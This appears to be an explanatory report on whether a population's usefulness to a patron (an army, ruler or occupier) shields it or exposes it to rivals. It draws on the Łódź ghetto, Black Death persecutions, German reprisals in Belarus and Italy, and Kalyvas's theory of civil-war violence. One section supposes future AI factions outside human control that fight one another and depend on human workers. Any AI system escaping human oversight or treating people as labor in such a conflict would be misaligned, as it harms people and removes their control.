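# Whether usefulness to a patron makes a human population safer or more exposed

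## What does it mean for a population to be useful to a patron?

Armies, rulers and states have long used the work of people outside their own ranks, such as farmers who feed a garrison, porters, interpreters, craftsmen, moneylenders and local guards. An army that hires the people of a village has a reason to guard the village, but its enemy now has a reason to burn it to stop the work. Whether the villagers are safer with the job than without it depends on whether the army does more to protect them than the enemy does to harm them, which may vary from war to war.

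A patron is a power that benefits from a population's work and can protect or harm the people who do it. The word comes from the Roman *patronus*, which *Patron-client ties among the Bugis and Makassarese of South Sulawesi* (Pelras, 2000) describes as a patrician with lower-ranking citizens, his clients, under his protection. The clients were legally free but not really independent. More generally, according to the reference article *Patron–Client Systems*, clients supply work, income, votes and military support in exchange for protection and access to resources. To cover questions of survival, the word must have a broader meaning here, and it implies no approval. An occupying army that takes labor at gunpoint counts as a patron, as does a regime that plans to kill its workers later.

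The client population consists of the people whose work serves the patron and their families and neighbors, even those who do not work for it. A rival is a power in conflict with the patron that could gain by depriving it of the population's work. The protection effect is how much the population's risk falls because the patron needs that work. The targeting effect is how much the risk rises because a rival wants to deny the patron that work, or to punish or deter it.

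Both effects occurred in Dak Son, a hamlet in South Vietnam, in 1967. About 800 of its people were refugees from Vietnam's hill peoples, the Montagnards. They had fled areas controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, who had forced them to work as farmers and porters. Dak Son had a defended perimeter and a 140-man militia, which repelled four attacks that year. On 5 December, some 600 Viet Cong attacked with 60 flamethrowers and killed about 250 civilians. Time's *The Massacre of Dak Son* reported that the aim was to frighten other Montagnards out of seeking government protection. It also said that the Viet Cong "missed the services" of the people who had left, and that 20,000 more Montagnards in the province might have followed them. Time was an American magazine writing about its country's enemy in wartime, so its account of the motives may be unreliable, though the attackers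 did surround the militia and then ignore it while they killed refugees. The case is also more complicated than that of a village hired by an army, because the Viet Cong had been the refugees' previous patron and was punishing them for withdrawing their labor.

### Safer from whom, and when

A client population can face three kinds of risk, and being useful to a patron can lower one while raising another. The patron itself may conscript, starve or kill the people it uses. The patron's rival may harm them while the conflict lasts. Whoever rules after the patron has gone may take revenge on them, as happened to many of the harkis, the Algerians who fought for France.

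Sometimes two patrons come to the same village in the same week. *The Logic of Violence*, by Kalyvas, quotes a description of the "twilight zones" in the German-occupied East, where neither the Germans nor the partisans had permanent control. The Germans came now and then to recruit forced labor and round up food. They left before dark, so the villagers who worked for them had no German protection at night, when the partisans could raid and take reprisals.

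Suppose, using invented numbers, that an occupying army has little use for a village. Of every 100 villagers, the army kills 6, its enemy kills 2, and the postwar rulers kill 1, for a total of 9. Now suppose the army comes to need the villagers' work. It stops most of its own abuses and kills 1 instead of 6. The enemy has a new reason to attack and would kill 8, but the army's guards reduce that to 5. After the war, the new rulers kill 4 instead of 1. The total is now 10. The protection effect prevents 8 deaths per hundred (5 through better treatment and 3 through the guards), but the targeting effect adds 9 (6 during the war and 3 after it), so being useful leaves the village slightly worse off. On the day before the army leaves, however, the useful village has lost 6 per hundred and the other has lost 8, so a villager writing a letter then could correctly report that the work was keeping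 people alive.

Two labels for the people most exposed are common in the historical record. An auxiliary is a local person who serves an outside army as a fighter, guard, guide or interpreter. A collaborator is a person whom one side of a conflict regards as helping the other. The accuser applies this label, and the accused may have sold eggs to a garrison or done nothing at all. The term is still used in conflicts since the Second World War. Edwards (2022), in *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines*, applied it to Ukraine a few months after Russia's invasion.

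### What the patron would lose and what the rival would gain

How much effort a patron will make for a population depends on what the patron would lose without it. The sociologist Emerson (1962) gave the standard account in *Power-Dependence Relations*. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B can help it get, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence. Scott (1972), in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia*, quotes the sociologist Peter Blau's version of the same idea, in which dependence on a supplier grows with the difference in value between its service and the next best alternative.

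A patron's stake in a population is what the patron would lose if the population's work stopped and the patron found the best replacement. If a café earns 500 dollars a day with its own baker's bread and would earn 420 with bread from a wholesaler, its stake in the baker is 80 dollars a day. People who argue that a population is safe because its work is important usually cite what the patron earns with that work, like the café's 500 dollars, rather than the stake.

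Replaceability is how easily the patron can get the same work from other people or from machines. Emerson's example is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends heavily on a lending agency if no other will lend to him, but a refusal matters little if he can borrow elsewhere. Similarly, a patron has a low stake in a population it can easily replace, even if the work is essential.

The American campaign in Afghanistan in 2001 is about as close to the other end as real cases get. *The Rise and Fall of Afghanistan's Local Defense Forces* (2025), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, judges that the US teams could not have won without Afghan fighters, and that the Afghans were highly unlikely to have won without US support. Nearly the whole US campaign depended on its Afghan auxiliaries at that point. Wright and colleagues (2025), writing on the later counterinsurgency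 there, note that collaboration by ordinary civilians can also significantly improve military operations and make soldiers more efficient.

Denial value is what the rival would gain if the population stopped working for the patron. It is different from the stake. If the café's baker quits and the customers go to the café opposite, that café gains. If they go to the supermarket instead, it gains nothing, although the first café loses just as much. In a war between two sides, however, denial value and stake tend to rise together, because most of what weakens one army helps the other. This is the root of the difficulty, since the facts that make people worth guarding also make them worth attacking.

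The patron's loss and the attacker's gain differ most clearly when an attack on a few people frightens many. *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?*, a study of the American drone war in Pakistan, found that strikes killed half as many militants after militants had killed collaborators, probably because the killings deterred later spying. The death of one informant may have been a modest loss to the United States, but the militants gained far more from the fear it spread than from silencing him.

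### Workers and families, output and lives

A patron needs the work a client population does, and a large part of any such population does none of it. The Łódź ghetto in German-occupied Poland is a stark example. Chaim Rumkowski, the head of its Jewish Council, believed that the Germans would let Jews live if they found them valuable, so he opened workshops. Echoes & Reflections' *The Ghettos* (2020), a teaching handout, reports over 100 factories, mostly textile factories. Workers got a daily portion of soup and a slice of bread.

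In the first days of September 1942, the Gestapo and police took 2,000 patients out of the Łódź ghetto's hospitals. The Nazis then ordered the deportation of another 20,000 people, including every child under ten and everyone over 65, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Children from the Lodz Ghetto are Transported to the Chelmno Death Camp*. Centrum Dialogu, which documents the ghetto's history, records that young children were already working in the factories that summer because a job might keep them off the transports. Wirtualne Muzeum Dziedzictwo Żydów Łódzkich's *Wielka Szpera (General Curfew)* describes a selection in which appearance and the ability to work also decided people's fate. The Germans murdered the deportees at Chełmno. By 14 September, all the ghetto's workplaces were producing again on the order of the German administrator Hans Biebow.

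The Nazis' stake in the workers' output helps explain why they left the tailors alive for the time being, but it doesn't explain why they wanted the children dead. Biebow's administration protected output, and it could do that while starving the workers and sending their families to a death camp. A population can therefore be useful to a patron who places almost no value on the lives of the people in it.

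Even a patron with no wish to kill anyone may reason this way about individuals. Scott remarks that a patron may depend on having many clients but very little on any one of them, much like an insurance company. An army with 10,000 porters would be stranded without them, but when one dies on the road it loses only one ten-thousandth of its carrying capacity, and less if it can hire a replacement. Its stake in the workforce is therefore a good guide to whether it will defend the district, but a poor guide to whether it will send a doctor when a porter falls ill.

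The same holds for whole groups. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves this in a bargaining model of humans and AI. If a buyer can get an input from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another, and each receives only what it would have had with no agreement, however badly the buyer needs the input. A coalition that jointly controlled the supply could escape this, which may be part of why patrons dislike such coalitions.

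A patron's rivals do not limit their attacks to the workers either. In March 1942 Professor Lindemann, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, endorsed the "de-housing" of German workers in a memorandum that Cherrett calls influential (*'Area Bombing' gets scientific support*, 2022). The plan was aimed at factory workers, but bombing their homes would also hit their children and parents. Scholars of civil war call violence selective when it targets individuals for what they did, and indiscriminate when it targets a group regardless of what its members did. A worker's family may escape selective violence if the attacker has good information. Indiscriminate violence exposes the family to the same risk as the worker, and the patron may not protect them.

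### Compared with what?

People arguing about patronage often go wrong by calling a population "safer" without saying what they are comparing its situation with. Mohseni separates two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is each party's situation if the other were absent, and the disagreement point is what each party has if both are present but fail to agree. A porter in an occupied district may be better off working for the army than refusing, but worse off than if the army had never come.

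Neither benchmark is quite right for judging usefulness, because the army and its enemy would be in the district however useful the villagers were. The fair comparison is with the same population, in the same place and war, if its work had been worth less to the patron.

Nobody observes that other population, so historians have to find stand-ins, and the obvious ones mislead. Villages that work for an army often lie on the roads the army uses, where the fighting would have reached them anyway. A minority whose neighbors already threaten it has more reason than most to look for a powerful protector, so it may suffer badly even if the patronage helped it. The refugees at Dak Son, for example, were in trouble with the Viet Cong before anyone guarded them. The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a patron with a choice may recruit in places it can easily hold, and its clients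 will then look safe for reasons unrelated to their work.

The way people remember these cases biases the evidence further. Dak Son is remembered for the one night its defense failed, and not for the four attacks its militia beat off that year. On that night, the helicopters that might have helped were away on another mission, and the only outside support, as Time reported, was a single gunship. When a patron wins its war, its helpers tend to become veterans and citizens, and few people go on calling them collaborators. Massacres of people who were no use to anyone are rarely remembered as evidence that being useful might have saved some of them. Some bias runs the other way, since patrons write flattering accounts of their own protection, and a community that a rival wiped out leaves few people to contradict them. Even allowing for that, the famous betrayals probably overstate the danger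 of usefulness, though we can't tell by how much from the cases alone. A fair count would start from a list of client populations compiled without knowing how each of them ended.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that pursue shared goals against other AI systems and are not under human control. None exists, so anything that history suggests about such factions is inference. But they might fight one another before they could run mines, chip plants and power grids without people. Each would then need human workers, and each could gain if the other lost them. Older speculation mostly leaves out this possible gain from a rival's loss. Samuel Butler conjectured in 1863 that machines will treat people kindly because they depend on them, but he was imagining a patron with no rival. Lo and Zhao (2026) open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*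 with his conjecture, and in their own model dependence does give people some protection, which weakens as AI grows more autonomous. How long dependence could protect or endanger people would depend on AI independence, Mohseni's term for the fraction of its output that an AI could keep without human work, from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (no dependence). Forecasts of when it might reach 1 differ by decades, as the debate between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* shows.

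## Does a power harm people less when it needs their work?

In the last section's invented example, an army killed far fewer villagers once it needed their labor. It is hard to tell from single cases whether real patrons behave this way. A fair test needs records of how the people in power treated many communities that were in similar circumstances but differed in usefulness. Researchers have compiled such records for two exceptionally violent periods, the Black Death and the German occupation of Belarus.

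### Jewish lenders in plague towns

Between 1347 and 1352, the Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population. Many townspeople blamed the Jews, accusing them of poisoning the wells. But many towns relied on Jews for credit, because the Church restricted lending at interest among Christians. Rulers had often encouraged Jews to settle because they wanted their loans and taxes. The plague could therefore give a town new reasons both to kill its Jewish community and to keep it.

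Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied which reason was stronger. Of the 1,869 western European towns in their data, 363 had a Jewish community in 1347, and they had estimates of plague deaths for 124 of those. People persecuted the community in 58 of the 124 towns (47%). There were pogroms in 53 towns and expulsions in 13, and some towns had both. At Toulon, attackers pillaged the Jewish street on the night of Palm Sunday 1348 and killed 40 people.

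The model includes two opposing effects of the plague. As more people die, the survivors feel more resentment toward whoever they hold responsible (the scapegoating effect). But a town that has lost much of its trade and tax revenue may need its remaining lenders more than before (the complementarities effect). The majority attacks the minority if resentment outweighs need, so the model alone can't predict whether a worse plague means more persecution or less.

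In the data, towns with higher plague mortality were generally less likely to persecute their Jews. The simplest estimate is an 83% chance of persecution in a town with no plague deaths, falling by 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point of mortality. That implies a 65% chance in a town that lost 20% of its people and a 29% chance in one that lost 60%. Without the assumption of a straight line, the chance rises to about 80% at 16% mortality and then falls. Where there was a pogrom, the attackers were also less likely to kill the whole community if mortality was higher.

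It seems unlikely that towns with many plague deaths were more tolerant for some other reason, because the plague struck erratically. Venice lost 60% of its people and Milan 15%, and mortality had no relation to a town's size or to how often it had persecuted Jews before 1347. Jedwab and colleagues also use instrumental variables, which are factors that changed how many people died in a town but had no other influence on whether it attacked its Jews. The plague entered Europe at Messina in Sicily, on ships bound for Genoa, and was deadliest in its early months. The first instrument is therefore how easily people could travel between a town and Messina, after allowing for the town's connections to everywhere else. The second is the number of months between the infection of Messina and the infection of the town. In the simple comparison, ten extra percentage points of mortality lower the chance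 of persecution by 9 points. They lower it by 16 points with the travel instrument and by 28 with the timing instrument.

The smaller estimates are easier to believe. In September 1348, interrogators at Chillon castle, in what is now Switzerland, tortured Jews into confessing that they had poisoned wells, and the story spread. Towns that the plague reached late had fewer deaths but also more time to hear the rumor, so the timing could have affected persecution independently of mortality. After adjustment for infection after that month and for distance to the towns that first received letters of warning, the estimated effect of 10 percentage points more mortality is a drop of only 5 points in the chance of persecution, which is still distinguishable from zero.

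Protection may not explain why the worst-hit towns had fewer massacres of Jews. The survivors may have been too sick, or too busy nursing the sick, to organize a massacre. The authors reply that a pogrom took only a crowd with axes and pitchforks, and that the pattern remains without the quarter of towns with the most deaths and the quarter with the fewest. People may also have stopped believing the rumor when they saw that Jews were dying too. Pope Clement VI cited those deaths against the rumor in a bull of September 1348, but 42 of the 58 persecutions came after it.

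If being needed protected Jews, the effect should be strongest where their work was most valuable. In the 51 towns where sources mention Jewish moneylending, each extra percentage point of plague mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. The authors take this as a sign that lenders became more valuable as the plague got worse. In their abstract, they go further and state that, for a given mortality, persecution was less likely where Jews played an important economic role.

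For moneylending, their own estimates imply the opposite over most of the range. The same regression starts the lending towns 60 points higher. If M is mortality in percent, the chance of persecution in a lending town exceeds the chance in another town by

0.60 − 0.008 × M

At 20% mortality, the lending town is 44 percentage points more likely to persecute its Jews. At 40%, about the average, it is 28 points more likely. The difference disappears only at 75% mortality, or about 65% under two narrower definitions of a lending town. Fewer than a quarter of the towns lost even half their people. So lending seems to have made a Jewish community's safety depend more on the town's need, while leaving it in more danger than other communities in all but the worst outbreaks.

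Part of this may come from the sources. The authors rely mainly on encyclopedia entries, and a longer entry is more likely to mention both a community's loans and its destruction. But lending also creates enemies in a way that tailoring doesn't, because a debtor gains if his creditor dies. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that this may explain why heavy mortality gave Jews less protection in towns that the plague reached in October, when farmers had to repay their spring loans. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor, since the same estimates imply that towns first infected in October rarely persecuted anyone at any level of mortality.

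A similar problem affects an apparent test of replaceability. Heavy plague mortality gave Jews no extra protection near Florence, Venice and the other centers of Christian finance, and the authors infer that Christian bankers made Jewish lenders easier to replace. However, the estimates for those towns are what one would get if none of them had persecuted its Jews, because persecution could not then have fallen as mortality rose.

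The results for trade support the protection effect somewhat more. The tenth of towns with the best access to markets were more likely than others to persecute their Jews until mortality reached about 45%. That threshold was about 33% for the largest tenth of towns and about 31% for towns where two medieval trade routes crossed. Since average mortality was near 40%, the estimates suggest that Jews in big towns and at crossroads were slightly safer than others in a typical outbreak, although the margins of error are wide. Market fairs made no difference.

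Even in a town that badly needed its lenders, some people needed them less than others. In Strasbourg, the council tried to protect Jewish merchants and lenders because it knew how much they mattered to the city. This angered the artisans and nobles, and guild members who saw the Jews as competitors. After the council was overthrown, the new government destroyed the Jewish community as one of its first acts. In Regensburg, where Jews lent to princes, clergy and the city's merchants, the community survived. Authorities are known to have tried to stop a persecution in 11 towns, and they succeeded in only three.

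The towns that attacked their Jewish communities probably harmed themselves too. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that after 1400 these towns were about a fifth smaller than they would otherwise have been, although they warn that other causes could explain the difference. If the estimate is right, towns with Jewish communities had much to lose by attacking them, and nearly half did so anyway.

### Broken railways in Belarus

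German forces in Belarus destroyed thousands of villages between 1941 and 1944, usually in reprisal for partisan activity. They sometimes surrounded a village, burned the houses and killed every resident they could find. The violence varied widely, even between similar districts. In the Liozno district they destroyed 210 villages and killed 8,097 people, while in Stowbtsy, which had comparable terrain and a similar position on the railway, they destroyed 12 and killed 349.

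Zhukov (2016), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, explains such differences by where an army gets its supplies. As long as trains bring fuel, ammunition and food from home, the army loses little by burning a village. When partisans blow up the track, the army needs villagers to clear the wreckage, cut timber, repair the line and make up for the missing supplies, which in this report's terms raises the patron's stake in them.

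At his war crimes trial in Minsk in 1946, the German general Johann-Georg Richert described a case in which the army's need for labor saved villages from being burned. In August 1942 partisans had destroyed the railway junction at Slavnoe, and the high command ordered the army to burn all the villages near the 137-kilometer line from Orsha to Borisov. Richert said he objected that the army needed the population to clear the tracks, and Field Marshal von Kluge agreed and persuaded the high command to drop the order. The army still shot 100 people, some of whom had nothing to do with the attack. A defendant has good reason to say he urged restraint, so the story is weak evidence by itself. But von Kluge did openly oppose reprisals along the railways, arguing that they would leave the Russian railway workers homeless and drive them to the partisans.

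To see whether Slavnoe was typical, Zhukov matched archival records of the destroyed villages to 7,917 train derailments and to partisan attacks that destroyed German garrisons, month by month in 192 districts. His estimates for the month after each kind of attack, which allow for earlier attacks and for fighting at the front, go in opposite directions:

| Partisan action | People killed in reprisals | Houses destroyed | Chance of a reprisal |
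|---|---|---|---|
| Derailing trains | −45% | −45% | −19% |
| Destroying garrisons | +136% | +234% | +65% |

Killing a German soldier gave the Germans a reason for revenge but created little new work that peasants could do, since his replacement had to come from Germany. Army Group Center also had a policy of burning every village within four kilometers of an attack on its troops. The partisans used both sabotage and garrison attacks, and the attacks often undid whatever restraint the sabotage had produced. Killings went up in months when the partisans did both in the same district.

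The fall in killings after derailments is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. Germans had been killing more people than usual in the districts where partisans then sabotaged the railway, and unusually violent months tend to be followed by calmer ones anyway. To address this, Zhukov examines Operation "Rail War", in August 1943, when partisans derailed 1,286 trains during the Battle of Kursk. Their headquarters chose the stretches of track for their importance to a front hundreds of kilometers away and did not formally consider the danger to villagers. Zhukov compared 507 villages near the sabotage with 507 similar ones beside the railway in the same districts. Over three months, killings fell by about 7 more people per village near the sabotage than in the comparison villages, and 28 more houses escaped burning.

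In the three months before the operation, the Germans had killed an average of about 5 people in each village near the sabotage and about 1 in each comparison village. A good part of the steeper fall in deaths near the sabotage could therefore be a return to normal after an unusually deadly period. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the statistical estimates for the war as a whole are in the same direction, but the true effect may be smaller than the headline figures.

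A more basic problem is that sabotage could have reduced reprisals without making the Germans value the villagers more. Troops who are guarding bridges can't burn villages, and trucks without fuel can't reach them. Zhukov acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of these shortages from that of the greater need for labor. The comparison within districts gives some support to the labor explanation, because villages near the broken track did better than their neighbors, while a shortage of fuel or men should have spared villages across the whole district. Potential usefulness did not protect villagers on its own, since without sabotage nearby, the Germans killed more people in villages close to the railway than in villages farther away.

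The restraint also depended on which Germans were in charge. The ground army relied on the railways, and its commanders argued for sparing villages. The air force relied on them less, and its units followed Göring's orders to burn everything near a derailment. The SS death squads, whose task was to kill civilians, were just as harsh. Villagers could not know which force would come, and their value to the army as workers did little to protect them from the other two. It protected Jews even less. Districts where Jews had made up 30% of the prewar population saw about 26 more killings a month than districts with hardly any Jews.

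### When an army in trouble kills more

Cutting an army's supplies might equally make it more dangerous. Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2019), in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, argue that soldiers kill civilians when they feel vulnerable. An army on the move has stretched supply lines and few informants. It can't tell insurgents from villagers, it takes food and fuel where it finds them, and it worries that people will tell the enemy where it is. Near Caiazzo in southern Italy, in October 1943, German soldiers saw flares rise from a country house close to their command post. Their lieutenant guessed that the people there were signaling to the approaching Allies and had 22 civilians shot, including women and children.

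Italy is a good place to test this because the front alternately moved and stood still. It stayed on the Gustav Line, south of Rome, until the line collapsed in June 1944. The Germans then retreated rapidly, and the front settled on the Gothic Line, north of Florence, in the autumn. Costalli and colleagues divided the country into 25-kilometer squares and compared those the front passed through with squares in the far north. They matched the squares on mountainous terrain and past voting for the radical left, since partisans were more likely to be active in such places. When the front moved, German and Fascist forces killed two to three more civilians per square each month than they otherwise would have. When it stopped, killings within 25 kilometers of the new line fell by about 17 per square each month, and the fall was smaller farther back.

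These results count against the idea that an army short of supplies treats locals better because it needs them. But they come from a test of moving fronts, and sabotage behind a stationary front may have different effects. The two studies agree on the effect of attacks against soldiers. In a closer analysis of the Emilia-Romagna region, Costalli and colleagues found about five more civilian deaths in the same area and week for each German or Fascist soldier the partisans killed.

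The difference between Belarus and Italy may lie in how long the army expected to stay. Suppose that a village's labor is worth 100 a week to an army, and that the army thinks the villagers might betray it, which would lose it 1,000. If it expects to hold the district for a year, killing them would lose it 5,200 in work, so it will probably look for another way to keep them quiet. If it expects to leave in a week, it would lose only 100. A patron benefits from keeping people alive for their future work, so an army in retreat has little to gain by sparing them. In August 1943 the front was still far to the east of Belarus, and the army needed the railway for the months ahead. The Germans who killed 83 people at Niccioleta in Tuscany on 13 June 1944 were covering a retreat, and the Allies liberated nearby Grosseto two days later.

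Researchers who study rebels disagree in the same way. Zhukov cites Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), among others, as finding that rebels with foreign sponsors are more likely to harm civilians, because they depend less on local support. Governments fighting abroad, whose supplies also come from elsewhere, seem to behave similarly. In the data he uses, the median incident of government violence killed 103 people inside the government's own territory and 153 outside it. But an army abroad also differs from one at home in many other ways, including how much it cares about the people it meets.

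But work that Costalli and colleagues review suggests that an armed group that loses its outside resources often treats civilians worse, when it should treat them better if depending on them made it restrained. Wood (2014) argues that rebels who lose battles run short of resources and then harm civilians more. Wood, Kathman and Gent (2012) find that when a foreign power intervenes in a civil war, the side it strengthens tends to harm civilians less and the side it weakens tends to harm them more. That is hard to explain if foreign support is dangerous mainly because it frees a group from needing the locals. Foreign sponsors may make rebels more violent for some other reason, or may tend to choose rebels who are already violent.

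It probably also matters whether the group needs people's property or their continuing work. Hungry rebels can shoot a farmer who resists and still take his grain, but a railway engineer who shoots his track gang loses the labour he needs. A group that needs people's property may therefore have a reason to rob them, while one that needs their continuing work has at least a reason to leave them alive. This would help explain why the clearest evidence of restraint comes from repair work in Belarus, and why the evidence from groups that live by plunder looks so different.

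### What work bought in the Łódź ghetto

Chaim Rumkowski planned to save the Łódź ghetto through continued factory work, much of it for the German army. The work gave the occupiers, or at least the administrators and military buyers who profited from it, a real stake in the ghetto.

Rumkowski's policy of survival through work did not save most of the people in the Łódź ghetto. In the first five months of 1942, the Germans sent more than 50,000 of them to their deaths at Chełmno. On 4 September, after the Germans had demanded the children and the old as well, Rumkowski told parents in a public speech that they must hand over their children, because he had to cut off limbs to save the body. By his reasoning, the people who could not work endangered those who could. The Germans also divided people by their ability to work, and his policy left him with no argument against that division.

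The Germans made one exception. They exempted the children of the ghetto policemen and firemen because they needed those men's help with the roundup. They could spare a worker's family when they wanted something from him that week and believed he would otherwise refuse. A seamstress had no such leverage, because she would starve if she stopped sewing and the Germans could put someone else at her machine.

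After September 1942 the Łódź ghetto was in effect a labor camp, and for more than a year and a half there were no further large deportations. In that time the Germans destroyed the other large ghettos of occupied Poland, including the bigger one in Warsaw. In the spring of 1944 about 75,000 people were still alive in Łódź. It is reasonable to credit much of this to their work, since the ghetto was unusual both in how much it produced and in how long it lasted. The work did protect people, and it gave most of them nearly two more years.

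Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, then ordered the liquidation of the ghetto, and the Germans killed most of the people in it. They sent about 7,000 to Chełmno in June and July and more than 60,000 to Auschwitz in August, including Rumkowski. The ghetto's factories were still working, and Germany was shorter of labor than ever.

The model of the plague towns helps explain why. A majority that resents a minority will still leave it alone if its need for the minority is stronger. But when a patron wants every member of a population dead, their work has to outweigh that wish every month the patron is in power, because a single decision to kill them is enough. The people with a stake in the workshops, such as the German administrator Hans Biebow, also lacked the final say, as had Strasbourg's council, which wanted to keep its lenders. The Soviet advance probably made matters worse, because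 it left the Germans little time either to use the ghetto's labor or to murder its people.

Rumkowski's defenders point out that the plan nearly worked. At the beginning of August 1944 the Red Army was on the Vistula, roughly 120 kilometers from Łódź, and it stayed there for more than five months. Had it kept advancing, it might have found tens of thousands of people alive, and Rumkowski might be remembered differently. That is a fair point about his judgment, although the Germans emptied other camps as the front approached and might have done the same in Łódź. An earlier Soviet arrival would also not have saved the children deported and killed in September 1942.

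After the last transport, the Germans kept several hundred Jews in the ghetto to clear the buildings and collect whatever was worth sending to Germany. They meant to kill these workers as well, and had graves ready in the Jewish cemetery. But the clearing went on into January 1945, and when the Soviet offensive came, the workers hid. On 19 January the Red Army entered the city and found them alive.

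## When do rivals attack people for being useful to the other side?

The workers in Łódź had little to fear from Germany's enemies. In most wars, though, people who work for an army also risk attack by the opposing army, which may want to stop their work, punish them for it, or deter others from taking it up. These motives endanger different people, and quitting the job protects against some motives better than others.

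### Stopping, punishing and deterring

Suppose an occupying army hires townspeople to rebuild a bridge. If its enemy only wants to keep the bridge down, the obvious target is the one engineer who knows how to build it, before he finishes. Killing laborers achieves little, because the army can hire more. The engineer can save himself by leaving town, since the enemy gains as much from his absence as from his death. But an enemy that can't find him may shell the whole site, because it can stop the work without knowing who did what.

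An enemy that wants to punish people chooses its victims by their guilt. It may kill a foreman who informed on his neighbors before it kills a man who was more useful to the other side but worked at gunpoint, and it will still want to kill the foreman after he has quit. *Who Deserves to Die*, a study of Kenya's Mau Mau rebels that draws on captured documents and interviews with veterans, describes killing of this kind. The fighters shared a moral code about whom they should kill and why, part of which was much older than the rebellion, but they argued about some of the victims.

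Deterrence works through fear, as it probably did in Pakistan's drone war, so the victim can be someone the army could quickly replace, such as a cook. Attackers have the most to gain early on, while many people are still deciding whether to take the army's money, and they want the death to be widely known. In Iraq's Anbar province, insurgents murdered a sheikh who had helped the Americans recruit his fellow tribesmen, then desecrated his body. American officers took this as a warning to future recruits.

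An attacker that wants to deter people from working for its rival also has to spare those who refuse. If it kills villagers whether or not they help the rival army, they may as well help and at least get a wage and perhaps a guard. Massacres are therefore a poor way to discourage collaboration, although they can stop work already under way.

### Where the informers are

To punish or deter collaborators, an army has to find out who they are. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, describes how hard this is in a war without front lines, where fighters and spies hide among civilians. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small American and allied operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Insurgents also can't tell which of their neighbors will betray them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal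 within its own ranks than to German action.

An army depends on civilians to name the people helping its enemy, because their neighbors know who they are. Kalyvas assumes very little about which side most civilians prefer. A Vietnamese farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in the government's election the next morning, with an official watching him both times. His behavior depends heavily on who can reach him, and therefore on who controls the village. Krause, Masullo and Paddon Rhoads credit Kalyvas with showing that armed groups and civilians produce the violence jointly.

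His theory divides a country at war into five zones. The government fully controls one and the insurgents fully control another, and each can keep its enemy out day and night. In two more, one side is dominant but its enemy can still get in, perhaps after dark. In the fifth, the two sides are evenly matched.

Where one side has full control, it has few collaborators to punish, because few people dare to help its enemy and most have no enemy nearby to help. Where it is dominant but not in full control, some villagers help the enemy, and their neighbors can report them fairly safely because the dominant side is usually there to protect informers. Kalyvas predicts that selective violence will peak in these places, because the dominant side has both collaborators to kill and the information to find them. In an evenly contested village, many people may be helping both sides, but anyone who informs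 on them risks being the next victim, so people keep quiet and neither side singles out many people to kill.

Where the enemy is in control, an army has almost no informers, so it can't single out the people helping the enemy. If it attacks at all, it has to attack the whole place, by shelling it or burning it down. Indiscriminate violence therefore increases as an army's control falls. Kalyvas thinks this violence usually backfires, because survivors turn to the other side if it can protect them.

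The theory implies that the kind of danger facing people who are useful to a patron depends on how much control the patron has. Where the patron has firm control, they are fairly safe from assassins but may die in a raid or bombardment aimed at everyone. They are most likely to be singled out where the rival is dominant and the patron is present only occasionally. Collaborators are relatively safe in evenly contested villages, even though the fighting may be worst there.

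Kalyvas tested this on the Argolid, a farming region in southern Greece, by reconstructing who killed whom in each village during the German occupation and civil war of 1943 and 1944. Selective killings were concentrated where one side was dominant but not in full control, and evenly contested villages had few. He later described this setting as limited, but *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reports that he and Kocher found a similar pattern in Vietnam, using the American military's ratings of who controlled each hamlet. The Viet Cong killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those that were fully under their control, contested or on the government's side. The government and its American allies bombed and shelled hamlets most heavily where the Viet Cong had full control.

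### Strong rivals, and rivals that share a village

Later studies found that armies learned whom to target even in places where, under this theory, people should have been too afraid to inform. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighborhoods that the guerrillas almost controlled. Vargas found that their information came mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where its own control was incomplete. Bhavnani and colleagues attribute this to Israel's vastly greater power. A patron's control of an area therefore protects its helpers less if the rival is rich enough to pay informers or skilled at interrogating prisoners.

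A government can also frighten people into informing. In unpublished work on Vietnam that Kalyvas reviews, Douglass found that the government obtained information even from contested and rebel areas, possibly because villagers feared random bombardment if they gave it none. Communities that informed more suffered less indiscriminate violence, such as bombing, but more selective violence against individuals who had been denounced.

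Some killings that look like punishment for collaboration have other purposes. The paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja also killed to protect a trade in stolen petrol and a protection racket. Eck and Hultman argue that rebels who are losing ground attack civilians to show that the government can't protect them, and so strengthen the rebels' position in negotiations. Rebels choose these victims because they live under the patron, and it makes little difference whether they work for it. This motive is hard to distinguish from trying to stop people changing sides, as Kalyvas acknowledges, because in either case rebels would kill more when they are losing.

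Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, a discussion paper, put the core of the theory into equations. An armed group suspects that someone in its territory is passing information to its enemy, and it has a suspect. The probability that it has the right person is α, which the authors set equal to the group's degree of control over the territory, from 0 to 1. If it releases the suspect, the information gets out and the group loses s. If it kills the right person, it loses nothing. If it kills the wrong one, it loses s plus c, where c is the cost of killing an innocent, since the real informer is still at large. Killing is the better choice for the group when

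(1 − α)(s + c) < s, or α > c/(s + c)

The informer gains r from helping the enemy, on a scale where death counts as −1. He takes the risk as long as

(1 − α) × r ≥ α, or α ≤ r/(1 + r)

Killings happen only when a group has an intermediate level of control. With less control, the group isn't sure enough that its suspect is an informer, and with more, the threat alone keeps people from informing.

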